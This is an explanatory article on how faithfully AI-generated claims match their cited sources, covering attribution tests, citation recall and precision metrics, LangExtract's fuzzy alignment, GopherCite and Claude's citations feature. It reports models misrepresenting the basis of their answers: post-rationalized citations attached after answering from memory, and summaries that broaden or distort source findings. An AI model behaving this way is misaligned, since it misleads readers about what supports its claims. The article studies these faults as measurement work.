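# Faithfulness of AI-generated claims to their cited source passages

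## What a link from a claim to a source passage can promise

In work on language models, source attribution means attaching to a model's statement a reference to the text that is supposed to support it. The reference may be a number after a sentence, a highlighted stretch of a PDF, a quotation in a side panel or a pair of character positions in a database row. A claim is a statement by an AI system that someone could check against a source. The source passage, or span, is the text the system links to the claim, and a pointer is the machine-readable address of that passage. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers and found that 75% used the term citing for this practice, 62% attributing and 13% quoting, with some papers using more than one term.

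### Two ways to produce a linked claim

In fact extraction, a developer gives a general-purpose language model a document and a prompt, and the model returns a record. The prompts in *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) are typical. They contain a description of the application, a short explanation of the task, a schema (the list of things to look for), a small example of the output, and then the paragraphs to extract from. The output is usually JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. According to *Structured Data Extraction from Real Estate Documents* (2026), production systems commonly require a fixed set of fields, with null wherever the document has no value. This requirement controls only the form of the record, so the values can still be wrong. A wrong value is probably worse than a missing one for someone who will use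 the record, because it looks like any other value, although *LLMStructBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of extraction, treats a missing value as the more serious error. A record of drug, outcome and percentage also doesn't show where in the document the percentage came from, so the developer has to ask the model for that link or compute it afterwards.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) starts from a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a model's parametric memory (the facts stored in its weights during training) with a searchable index of Wikipedia. In a typical current system, software first cuts the collection into chunks, and an encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question arrives, the encoder turns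 it into a vector too, and the system numbers the few chunks whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it and pastes them into a prompt. The standard template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes instructions to answer only from the supplied context, state when the context is insufficient, and cite chunks by number. In newer agentic systems, the model chooses at run time whether to search, for what and how often, but the underlying stages stay the same (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*).

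The model therefore generates the citation number in such an answer just as it generates the surrounding words. Retrieval gives the model passages but does not record which passage led to which sentence. Schreieder and colleagues likewise write that standard RAG needs an added mechanism to provide any attribution.

### Five promises

A reader who sees a link beside a claim may be assuming any of these:

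1. The pointer leads to real text.
2. The quotation is verbatim: it matches the source character for character, or with only the small differences that a stated rule allows.
3. The passage supports the whole claim.
4. The model relied on the passage when it wrote the claim.
5. The source is itself true, and the claim represents it fairly.

An invented example shows how they can differ. A trial report contains the sentence "Atorvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 38% in adults with diabetes after 12 weeks". (Atorvastatin is a common cholesterol drug, and LDL is the kind of cholesterol doctors try to reduce.) A system produces the claim "Atorvastatin lowers LDL cholesterol by 38%" and links it to that sentence.

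Suppose the pointer gives characters 4,010 to 4,092 of the report, and the sentence does occupy those 82 characters. The panel beside the claim could still misquote it as "Atorvastatin lowers LDL cholesterol by 38%", because the model retyped the passage and tidied the wording. Invented sources are mostly a problem of models without retrieval. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, recall that early versions of ChatGPT often produced broken links and made-up titles, whereas Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG, never cited a document outside the five they had given it. A working pointer can still be imprecise. In the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 43% of the systems cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs, 12% sentences and 2% individual tokens (words or pieces of words).

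If software copies the 82 characters directly, the quotation is exact but still does not fully support the claim. The source reports a past result in adults with diabetes over 12 weeks. The claim gives no population or duration, and its present tense makes 38% sound like a general property of the drug. The passage matches the claim on the drug, the outcome and the figure, but does not show whether the figure holds for anyone else. The trial did not test the drug in people without diabetes, though many of them would accept the claim as ordinary shorthand.

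Models often make this error. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: from a quantified finding to an unquantified "generic" one, from past to present tense, and from a description to a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models did so least. Although those models are now old, it is still useful to know that a prompt explicitly asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models overuse generic claims because they overrate their credibility. The error can also arise before the model starts writing. Fixed-length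 chunking sometimes cuts a sentence in the middle, and a cut after "38%" would remove the diabetes and the 12 weeks from the only text the model receives.

The passage supports every part of the corrected claim, "In adults with diabetes, atorvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 38% after 12 weeks." But the model may have learned the figure in training, written the sentence from memory and cited whichever passage happened to match. If so, it would have written the same sentence without the passage, which means it didn't rely on the passage even though the passage supports the claim.

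Finally, suppose the model did use the passage. The report may still be wrong, because someone typed 38 for 28. Or its next paragraph may explain that the 38% covers only the patients who finished the course, after a third had dropped out. In that case the quotation is exact and the sentence supports the claim, but the reader comes away with a false picture of the report. The suitability of the source matters here too. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, used a language model to grade 761,495 citations from ten search-connected models. It graded 30.6% as distorting their source and 27.1% as coming from a type of source unsuited to the question, such as a personal blog for a medical query. The models that distorted least tended to choose less suitable sources. (Source type is only a stand-in for truth, of course. An official page can be wrong.)

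A link can satisfy a later item on the list without satisfying the one before it. The original atorvastatin claim very likely relied on the passage, since condensing a text tends to drop qualifiers, even though the passage doesn't support it. A cited passage can also fully support a claim when the system quotes nothing from it.

### Support and the "according to" test

The usual definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, in which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a standard they call "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement *s*, interpreted at a given time, is attributable to *P*, the parts of a collection that the system points to, if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

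The test works only on a statement that a reader can interpret alone. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to what linguists call the explicature, a paraphrase that spells out what the sentence means in its context: "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Their example passage gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the album's release (November 1968), but not his age. The statement still passes because the reader can calculate his age from those dates. Support therefore allows some inference, and how much is a matter of judgement. Rashkin and colleagues list as a difficult case a total running time of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, where the source gives 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. The addition is easy, but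 the reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy.

In their studies, five annotators judged each output in two steps. They first said whether they could understand it without seeing the source, because people who can see the source fill gaps in the output without noticing. Then they saw the source and said whether it supported *all* of the information. The instructions told them to mark the whole output "not fully attributable" if even one span was unsupported, if the wording was misleading, if important context was missing, or if a detail was slightly changed. An annotator who followed these instructions should reject "According to the trial report, atorvastatin lowers LDL cholesterol by 38%", though it sounds acceptable to a hurried reader.

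Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of scope. If a source report mistakenly gives 38 instead of 28, a claim of 38 is still fully attributable to it.

### Entailment, and software that tests for it

Asking the "according to" question about thousands of claims takes many annotators, so most evaluations instead use software to check whether the passage entails the claim. In linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) explains that language technology uses a looser definition. The annotation guidelines for an early dataset required the text to entail the whole hypothesis, but told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. The gap between the atorvastatin claim and its source is about as large as those guidelines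 allowed.

Later datasets have three labels. Given the premise that a woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog, "A woman is on the phone" is an entailment, "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral, and "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction. There is no label for partial support, so a claim that is half in the passage and half absent from it is labeled neutral, as is a claim about something else entirely.

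An entailment model (also called a natural language inference, or NLI, model) is a program trained on many such labelled pairs to label new ones. It receives a premise, here the cited passage, and a hypothesis, here the claim. One widely used model comes from *TRUE* (2022), a study of automatic measures of factual consistency. It has 11 billion parameters and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if not. Such models perform unevenly. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers and found none that stayed close to the best on every dataset.

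### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned the entailment test into two scores. Their benchmark, ALCE, splits an answer into sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where each sentence $s_i$ cites a set of passages $C_i$. Write $\phi(p, s)$ for the output of the entailment model, 1 or 0, with premise $p$ and hypothesis $s$, and $\text{concat}(C_i)$ for the cited passages joined into one text. Then

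$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \iff C_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1,$$

and the answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences. Precision concerns single citations. A citation $c$ in $C_i$ is "irrelevant" if it cannot support the sentence alone and the others manage without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1.$$

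A citation scores 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations in the answer.

Take four invented passages. A is the atorvastatin sentence. B is "Doctors often prescribe atorvastatin to adults with diabetes." C is "The trial enrolled 420 adults." D is "Muscle pain led 3% of the trial's participants to stop treatment." A model writes three sentences:

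| Sentence in the answer | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In adults with diabetes, atorvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 38% after 12 weeks. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| The trial enrolled 420 adults, and muscle pain led 3% of them to stop treatment. | C, D | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
| In short, atorvastatin lowers LDL cholesterol by 38%. | A | 0 | A: 0 |

B scores 0 because A suffices without it. C and D each score 1 because the sentence needs both. Recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. These figures assume that the entailment model rejects the last sentence. A more lenient model that accepts it despite the missing population and duration would give a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.80 for the same answer.

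Gao and colleagues acknowledge that precision suffers because the entailment model cannot recognise partial support. If the second sentence also cited E, "In all, 420 adults took part in the trial," that citation would be accurate and relevant. But the formula would mark both C and E as irrelevant, because either could be dropped if the other stayed. Adding this good source would lower precision for the whole answer from 0.60 to 2/6, or 0.33.

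An answer can also score highly just by copying its source. When Gao and colleagues used the top search result itself as the answer and had it cite itself, recall and precision both reached 99.4% on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Using only the result's first two sentences gave 98.7%, but the share of correct short answers fell to 18.9%, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT answering normally. Copied text is supported by its source almost by definition, but it may not answer the question. Both scores are still used, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to answers that also cite images and other media.

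### Reliance, and the two meanings of "faithfulness"

Neither score measures reliance, which is whether the passage influenced what the model wrote. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question of Germany's capital. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that takes the answer from the first document will cite that document. A model that produces the answer from its training and then looks for a document that agrees will cite the same one, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The outputs are identical, so comparing the claim with the passage cannot show which process produced them.

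Changing the passage is a better test of whether the model relied on it. If 38% in the passage is changed to 29%, a model that relies on the passage should write 29% or visibly draw on something else. Some systems fail this test by design because they add citations after writing the answer. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On ASQA, these answers were nearly as correct as those written from retrieved text (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall dropped from 73.6% to 26.7%. Even when a citation added this way supports its sentence, the passage played no part in producing the sentence.

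"Faithfulness" has two senses in this literature. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), it means that the cited source supports the claim, as judged by an entailment model. The best faithfulness score there is about 0.58, so some 42% of cited claims lack support. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), "citation faithfulness" means that the cited document causally influenced the statement. Wallat and colleagues, from whom that usage comes, also require that the document be among those retrieved and that it support the claim. They report that up to 57% of citations in one of their tests were unfaithful. The 57% and the 42% measure different faults. If every cited passage supported its claim, the 42% would fall to zero, but the system could still have written every claim from memory.

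## LangExtract: matching extracted facts back to the document

LangExtract is an open-source Python library that uses a language model to extract facts from documents. Google released it in July 2025, and by mid-2026 it had reached version 1.6.0. *Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) says the library maps every extracted item to its "exact character offsets in the source text", so a reviewer can see the item highlighted in the original document.

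In LangExtract, a language model selects what to extract and writes it out, and ordinary software then searches the document for that text. This design comes from medical research. In *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023), Google's PaLM 2 model processed clinical text in chunks, and a separate "resolver module" converted its output into medication records. Any position the software finds is in the real document, but whether the text there matches or supports the extraction depends on how strict the search is and on what the model wrote.

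### From instructions to extracted text

A developer gives the library a written instruction and one or more worked examples. In Goel and Kiraly's demonstration, the instruction asks for characters, emotions and relationships in order of appearance, quoted exactly from the text. The example is a line from *Romeo and Juliet* with three extractions. One of them has the class "emotion", the text "But soft!" and a feeling attribute of "gentle awe". The model then has to produce the same kind of list for a new text.

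A model that sees paraphrased extractions in its examples will probably paraphrase too. Since version 1.0.9, the library has checked that each example's extractions occur in that example's text, though by default a mismatch only triggers a warning, according to the release notes on the site NewReleases. Models also sometimes copy an extraction from an example instead of the document, according to LangExtract's README (the introduction that comes with the code). The later search usually catches this, because the copied text is unlikely to appear in the document.

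LangExtract sends long documents to the model in chunks of up to 1,000 characters by default. Documentation that an outside contributor proposed for LangExtract in April 2026 reproduces Google's code for this step. The software adds whole sentences to a chunk until the next one would exceed the limit. If a single sentence is too long, it cuts at the last line break, or between two words if there is no line break. This splits fewer sentences than cutting at a fixed length, but the model still processes each chunk separately. Chunks don't overlap. An optional setting repeats the end of the previous chunk in the prompt to help the model resolve pronouns such as "she", but it is off by default.

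The library can also go through the same document several times to find more facts. In the README's demonstration, it processes all of *Romeo and Juliet* (147,843 characters) in three passes, which takes at least 444 requests to the model.

### Why the model does not supply the positions

Models can't reliably count, so they can't be trusted to report where each extraction starts and ends, though asking them would be simpler. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the positions they predict "informed guesses". Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction*, call this method unreliable and avoid it in their system, which won a competition in extracting facts from texts on crop breeding. A wrong position is also hard to notice, because any position within the document points to real text.

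Programs that use the positions must also use the same units as the tool that produced them. An independent port of LangExtract to the programming language Elixir counts bytes instead of characters, and "é" takes two bytes. According to the port's guide, *Alignment and Spans*, the words "au lait" in "café au lait" therefore start at position 6. A program that counts 6 characters instead gets "u lait".

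LangExtract therefore asks the model to copy the words and uses software to find their positions in the document. This can fail because models tend to "fix" what they copy, correcting typos, capital letters or even facts. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) gave open-weight models 186 pairs of a claim and a text in Czech or Slovak, and asked for the shortest spans that supported the claim, copied verbatim. Mixtral 8x7B returned invalid output for 61.8% of the pairs. Qwen2.5 72B made the fewest such errors, but the larger gpt-oss-120b did unexpectedly badly. These are old models working in languages with fairly few speakers, and only the prompt required them to copy exactly. Claude's citations feature and VerbatimRAG avoid the problem by having software copy the quotation.

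Even an exact quotation doesn't identify a position if the same words occur several times. The software in *FiNERweb* (2025), a multilingual training dataset, marks every occurrence. Zhao and Wang have the model give the number of the occurrence, such as the third. LangExtract matches repeats in order, so it links the second "Ahab" in the model's list to the second "Ahab" in the chunk. Before the Elixir port adopted this rule, it gave every repeat within a chunk the position of the first mention. In a test on names, 32% of its exact links pointed to a position that another extraction already had, according to the port's *Changelog* (2026). Checking the quotation can't detect a link to the wrong occurrence, because the words are the same. This could be a serious error in a hospital record, where the same drug may appear in the admission list and again, with a different dose, in the discharge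 list.

### How the alignment works

In this setting alignment means matching the text that the model wrote to its location in the source. The Elixir guide describes Google's method as of version 1.6.0, plus one further change for repeated mentions. Google's own code, as the contributor's documentation reproduces it, has the same statuses and thresholds. (The port does differ in one detail, according to its notes on the aligner: it compares leftover extractions with the source one at a time, whereas Google's version joins them into one text.)

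The software first splits the source and the extractions into lower-case tokens, which here means words, numbers and punctuation marks. It then tries increasingly tolerant kinds of match and records the result as a status:

- **Exact:** the extraction's words appear in the source as an unbroken run, ignoring capitals.
- **Lesser:** only the opening words of the extraction appear in the source, typically because the model stitched two quotations together or added words of its own. The link covers only the opening words.
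- **Fuzzy:** enough of the extraction's words appear in the source in the same order, possibly with other words in between.
- **Not found:** nothing in the source is close enough. The position is then empty (None in the Python version), but the extraction stays in the results.

The fuzzy stage looks for the longest common subsequence, the largest set of words that occur in the same order in both texts. Version 1.3.0 introduced this method because it is faster than the old one. The software also ignores most plural endings, so "patients" matches "patient". Suppose that the extraction has $n$ tokens, that $k$ of them match, and that the shortest stretch of source containing the matches is $w$ tokens long. With the default settings, the software accepts the link if

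$$k \ge \lceil 0.75\,n \rceil \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k}{w} \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

The brackets mean rounding up, so a two- or three-word extraction must match completely, a four-word extraction may contain one wrong word, and an eight-word extraction may contain two.

Suppose the source is "patient reports chest pain today" and the model extracts "denies chest pain today". An exact match fails because "denies" isn't in the source. A lesser match also fails because it must begin with the extraction's first word. In the fuzzy stage, three of the four extracted words match ("chest", "pain" and "today"), which is the minimum required. They are adjacent in the source, so the density is 3/3, far above the minimum of one third. The software accepts the link and returns characters 16 to 32, "chest pain today".

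The meaning is now reversed, and the highlight leaves out "reports", the only word that shows it. A reviewer who reads just the highlighted words will find all three of them in the extraction. Other extractions from the same source would give these results:

| What the model extracts | Status | Linked text |
|---|---|---|
| chest pain | exact | chest pain |
| chest pain today and nausea | lesser | chest pain today |
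| denies chest pain today | fuzzy | chest pain today |
| denies chest pain | not found | none |
| patient denies chest pain today | lesser | patient |

"Denies chest pain" fails because only two of its three words match, which is below the 75% threshold. The software therefore catches the shorter version of the error but misses the longer one. In the last row, the first word, "patient", matches and the next word doesn't. The 75% rule applies only to fuzzy matches, so one matching word out of five is enough for a lesser link.

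The density rule is also quite permissive, since three matching words can lie anywhere within a stretch of nine. If a note reads "Chest clear, no pain reported today" and the model extracts "reports chest pain today", the software again finds "chest", "pain" and "today" in the right order, this time within a stretch of seven tokens, and links the extraction to a sentence that contradicts it.

Fuzzy matching exists for harmless differences, such as a curly apostrophe in the source and a straight one in the extraction. In the port's test on names, Google's version made 45 fuzzy links and failed to locate only one extraction. A developer who discarded every inexact match would probably have lost some good links. But the filter recommended in the README keeps every extraction with a position, including the chest-pain error. The port's guide has better advice for anyone who needs verbatim text,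 which is to compare the linked text with the extraction again.

An extracted fact can match the source text exactly and still reverse its meaning. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) gives the example "the patient denies use of metformin", where metformin is a diabetes drug. If the model extracts "metformin" and labels it a medication, the word matches the source, but the record wrongly shows that the patient takes the drug. Any later check, such as one for dangerous drug combinations, then uses the false record and cannot detect the error.

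Stricter string matching rejects some wrong links but still accepts others. *From Regulatory Approvals to Patents* (2026), which extracted terms from documents on heart devices, accepted a fuzzy match only if the two strings were at least 85% similar letter by letter. By that measure "denies chest pain today" and "reports chest pain today" are about 79% similar (five edits in 24 characters), so the rule would reject the link. But it would accept "postoperative hypotension" and "postoperative hypertension", which are about 92% similar, even though they mean low and high blood pressure after surgery. LangExtract wouldn't accept that pair as a fuzzy match, because only one of the two words matches, but the shared opening word is enough for a lesser link to "postoperative". Clinicians who validated the hospital records in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) had a separate category, "clinically altered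 meaning", for errors like this, where the wording is close to the source but differs in a way that would affect a clinical reader.

### How often the copied text matches

Recent models copy source text well. In *From Regulatory Approvals to Patents*, 97.9% of 714,907 extracted mentions matched the source exactly, 0.2% differed only in capitalization, and 0.7% passed the fuzzy test. The software rejected the remaining 1.2% as absent from the source. *PaliBench* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to extract matching segments from two English translations of Buddhist texts. About 95% of the segments were verbatim or nearly so, and the software couldn't locate 0.2%. Most of the rest were passages that the translators had abbreviated and the pipeline had filled in, or places where the text referred the reader elsewhere.

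The best figures for LangExtract itself come from the port's changelog. On a collection of dialogue, the Python original and the port both linked 93.7% of extractions exactly. The changelog also shows that without a standing instruction to copy exact substrings and return an empty list for passages with nothing relevant, the model produced dozens of repeats of the worked examples and stitched-together paraphrases that the software couldn't locate in the source.

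Failure rates can look misleadingly low when most fields have nothing to extract. In *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), a pipeline filled in 53 fields for each of 24,588 abstracts about sarcoma, a type of cancer. Only 0.5% of the fields failed, and in 61% of those failures the model's evidence was not in the abstract. But in a random sample of 5,300 fields, only 1,116 had an answer in the abstract. If that sample is typical, the model gave evidence that did not exist for about 1.4% of the fields that had an answer, close to the 1.2% for heart devices.

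Checking quotations against the source can miss errors. In the same sample, the pipeline had already rejected evidence that wasn't in the abstract, but its answers still differed from the reference in 57 of the 1,116 fields (5.1%). In 34 of these, the pipeline gave an answer where the reference had none. Some of the disagreements may be faults in the reference, but disagreements were several times as common as invented quotations.

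Finding the right place is much harder than finding some matching string. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested commercial extraction systems on business documents and counted a field as grounded only if both the value and its location were correct. The best system, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, had an F1 score of 84.9% for finding the right page but only 46.4% for finding the right words. (F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system returned.) Another system, Datalab, scored 48.5% for pages and 2.0% for words. These scores can't be compared directly with the 98% for exact copying, because a wrong value also lowers them. But they suggest that string matching is an easy test to pass, especially when the same number occurs many times in a document.

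### What lies outside the link

LangExtract searches only for the extraction's text, not its class or attributes. The port's guide describes attributes as "untrusted". For example, a model could extract "Metformin" from the hypothetical note "Metformin stopped in March because of nausea" and give it the class "medication" and the attribute "status: current". The link would be exact and the highlighted word correct, but the status, which a doctor would act on, would be false. Chunking makes this error more likely. If the note mentions metformin at the end of one chunk and the decision to stop it at the start of the next, the model labels the drug without the decision in its input.

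A developer can reduce the problem by extracting the status separately, so that "stopped in March" gets its own link. Goel and Kiraly describe a similar approach for medications, in which the library extracts drugs and dosages and then connects them. But the model still matches each dosage to a drug, and no search of the text can confirm that the match is correct.

Some attributes come from the model's general knowledge instead of the document, which Goel and Kiraly present as a feature. The README's sample sentence reads "Lady Juliet gazed longingly at the stars, her heart aching for Romeo". A developer could prompt the model to add that Juliet is a daughter of the Capulet family. This is true in Shakespeare's play, but the sentence doesn't mention it, and the record would store it beside a correct link to Juliet's name. The addition is harmless here, but in data extracted from a patient's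 notes, a plausible diagnosis inferred from a list of drugs would look exactly like one that a doctor had written down.

Checking links can't catch facts that the model never extracted, because those facts have no links. Some omissions come from the software. Since version 1.2.0, when the library can't parse the model's output for a chunk, it skips the chunk by default and continues. This keeps one bad response from ruining a long job, but the results then contain nothing from up to 1,000 characters of the document and look the same as if that text had contained no facts. The Elixir port instead returns a list of errors with the position of each failed chunk.

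Extra passes help with omissions, but the rule for merging them can preserve mistakes. When extractions from two passes overlap in the source, the library keeps the one from the earlier pass. If the first pass produces "denies chest pain today" and the second correctly produces "reports chest pain today", their source positions overlap and the library discards the correct one. An extraction without a position can't overlap with anything, so the merge always keeps it.

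Omission can be far more common than invented text. In *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026), a model found only 48% of the spans that record a clinical decision. Recall was 58% for the most telegraphic spans and 24% for those with the largest share of stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"). A model is therefore more likely to extract an order like "start aspirin 81 mg daily" than a statement like "we talked about it and she would like to hold off on the surgery for now". A reviewer using LangExtract's highlighted view of the whole document has some chance of spotting such an omission if they also read the unhighlighted text.

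## Claude's citations feature and VerbatimRAG: quotations copied by software

In Claude's citations feature and VerbatimRAG, the model chooses a passage and ordinary software copies it from the stored document, so the model can't correct a typo or change "reports" to "denies" in the quotation. LangExtract instead has the model write out a quotation and then searches the document for it. Models vary widely in how accurately they write out quotations. In *VetScore* (2026), a test on veterinary questions, 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, compared with 42% of those from Mistral Small 4. When software does the copying, weak and strong models quote equally well and differ only in which passages they choose and what they write about them.

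### GopherCite and deterministic quoting

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, an early system that enforced exact quotation as the model wrote. GopherCite was a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that answered questions from Google Search results and gave one quotation as evidence. It wrote the claim first, then the document's title, then the quotation. Once the quotation began, software blocked any continuation that didn't match the document. Without this constraint, the model copied perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training.

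Because the claim comes first, the probability of an answer $a$ with evidence $e$, given a question $q$ and documents $c$, splits into two parts:

$$P(a, e \mid q, c) = P(a \mid q, c)\; P(e \mid a, q, c).$$

The model could read the documents when it wrote the claim, but it picked the quotation afterward to fit the claim. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing to ensure that the quotation reflects why the model made the claim.

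Human raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of fact-seeking questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. These rates rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about. In one failure, GopherCite was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside. It answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that supported this. The raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why.

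TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, revealed a more serious problem. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to be plausible and supported, but only 22.2% to be true and informative. The underlying model, Gopher, scored 21.2% on the second measure without quoting anything. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and correctly quoted the company's slogan as evidence. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages this error. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has evidence only for the false answer.

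In April 2024 Matt Yeung of Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a simpler method called "deterministic quoting". Software splits the source into paragraphs and gives each one a unique reference string. The prompt asks the model to quote whole paragraphs together with their strings. When the model has finished, the software discards the quoted text, looks up each string in its index and shows the reader the original paragraph in a blue box. Any mistake the model made in copying, such as a wrong dose, therefore doesn't appear in the box. If a string isn't in the index, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

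Yeung cautioned that the model may choose an irrelevant paragraph and that its own commentary outside the box may still be false. In a preliminary test on 60 private examples, 92% of quotations were relevant, against 90% for ordinary RAG, which is probably a difference of one example. Invented content outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, a difference of about six examples. Yeung's prompt also told the model always to cite its sources, which he notes many RAG systems don't do, and this could explain part of the drop.

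### How Claude's citations work

Anthropic added citations to Claude's programming interface (API) in January 2025. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the feature handles the difficult parts of deterministic quoting, although developers still have to find the relevant documents themselves. Anthropic's *Search results* describes how developers with an existing retrieval system can supply the retrieved passages so that Claude can cite them.

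The current documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, sets out the steps. A developer sends documents with a question and switches citations on. Software cuts plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude writes its answer and adds references to those sentences in an internal format, and software then converts each reference into the cited text and its position. The kind of pointer depends on the document:

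| Document | Smallest unit Claude can cite | Pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Sentence | Start and end characters |
| PDF with extractable text | Sentence | Start and end pages |
| Custom content | Block chosen by the developer | Start and end blocks |

In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the developer asks what color the grass is. Claude answers "green", and the response links that word to characters 0 to 20, which cover the first sentence and the space after it.

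Citing whole sentences helps readers notice when a claim drops a qualifier. If Claude cites the atorvastatin sentence, the quotation must include "in adults with diabetes after 12 weeks", because the software can't return half a sentence. Claude's own claim may still omit those words, but the reader can see the omission by comparing the claim with the quotation. This comparison takes more work with larger blocks. In one version of the example in Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a tutorial that the company has since updated, each help-center article is one block, so the cited text is the entire article.

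The PDF pointer gives only the page, so it is much less precise than the quotation. The quotation is copied from text that software extracted from the file, which can differ from the printed page. In the tutorial, a PDF breaks "self-improvement" across two lines. The extraction replaces the hyphen with an invisible control character, so the quotation appears as "selfimprovement". That would mislead nobody, but the same fault could turn a dose of "5-10 mg", broken after the hyphen, into "510 mg", even though the software copied its stored text perfectly.

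Claude can't cite some of the material it reads. This includes images in a PDF and scans without extractable text. Developers can also supply a title and background information that Claude reads but can't cite, so a claim based on a date given there would appear without a citation.

In other cases Claude doesn't cite a source. In the tutorial, a customer of an invented pet shop asks where their tracking number is. Claude's answer cites two sentences from the help pages, about the email that customers receive and whom to contact after 48 hours. It then adds, without a citation, that the order "likely hasn't shipped yet". This inference is sensible, but it is the answer to the customer's question, and nothing in the help pages could show whether it is true.

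### What Anthropic guarantees

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* stated that "citations are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November 2026 version omits this sentence and the comparison with prompted citations that contained it. But Anthropic still describes the same conversion of references into text, and still promises in its tutorial that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't supply. The software therefore probably behaves as before, although the main documentation no longer guarantees valid pointers.

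Anthropic has also added instructions for extracting facts. To get a citation for each value, Anthropic tells developers to ask Claude for one line per field and then convert the lines into a record. It also tells them to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because "The API doesn't guarantee either." This warning that Claude may not make any citations is consistent with the older promise that those it does make point to real text.

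Fact extraction usually produces JSON, and Anthropic warns that if the prompt asks for JSON alone, the response may contain few or no citations even though the request succeeds. In May 2026 the API rejected requests that combined citations with structured outputs, the setting that forces a response to follow a fixed schema. Anthropic explained that citations have to sit between pieces of text, and a strict schema leaves no room for them there. In 2025 Anthropic had already observed that a Claude model asked for a structured reply was unlikely to cite anything unless told to. A developer who wants both a clean record and reliable links has to build the record afterwards and count the missing citations.

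Anthropic claims more for the feature than it guarantees. In the opening lines of the documentation, it promises "the exact passages that support each claim", and in the launch announcement, Anthropic (2025) refers to "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses". The published steps include no check that a cited passage supports the claim or that the model used it to generate the response. As in ordinary RAG, the model generates the references, and the software only confirms that they point to passages in the source documents.

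The tutorial contains a mild example of the gap. It asks for the main idea of *Constitutional AI*, a paper by Anthropic on training a harmless assistant. Claude claims that Constitutional AI "is a method for" doing this, but the cited sentence begins "We experiment with methods for training a harmless AI assistant". The claim presents an experiment as an established method, which is the kind of broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in summaries of research. The exact quotation makes the change easy to spot.

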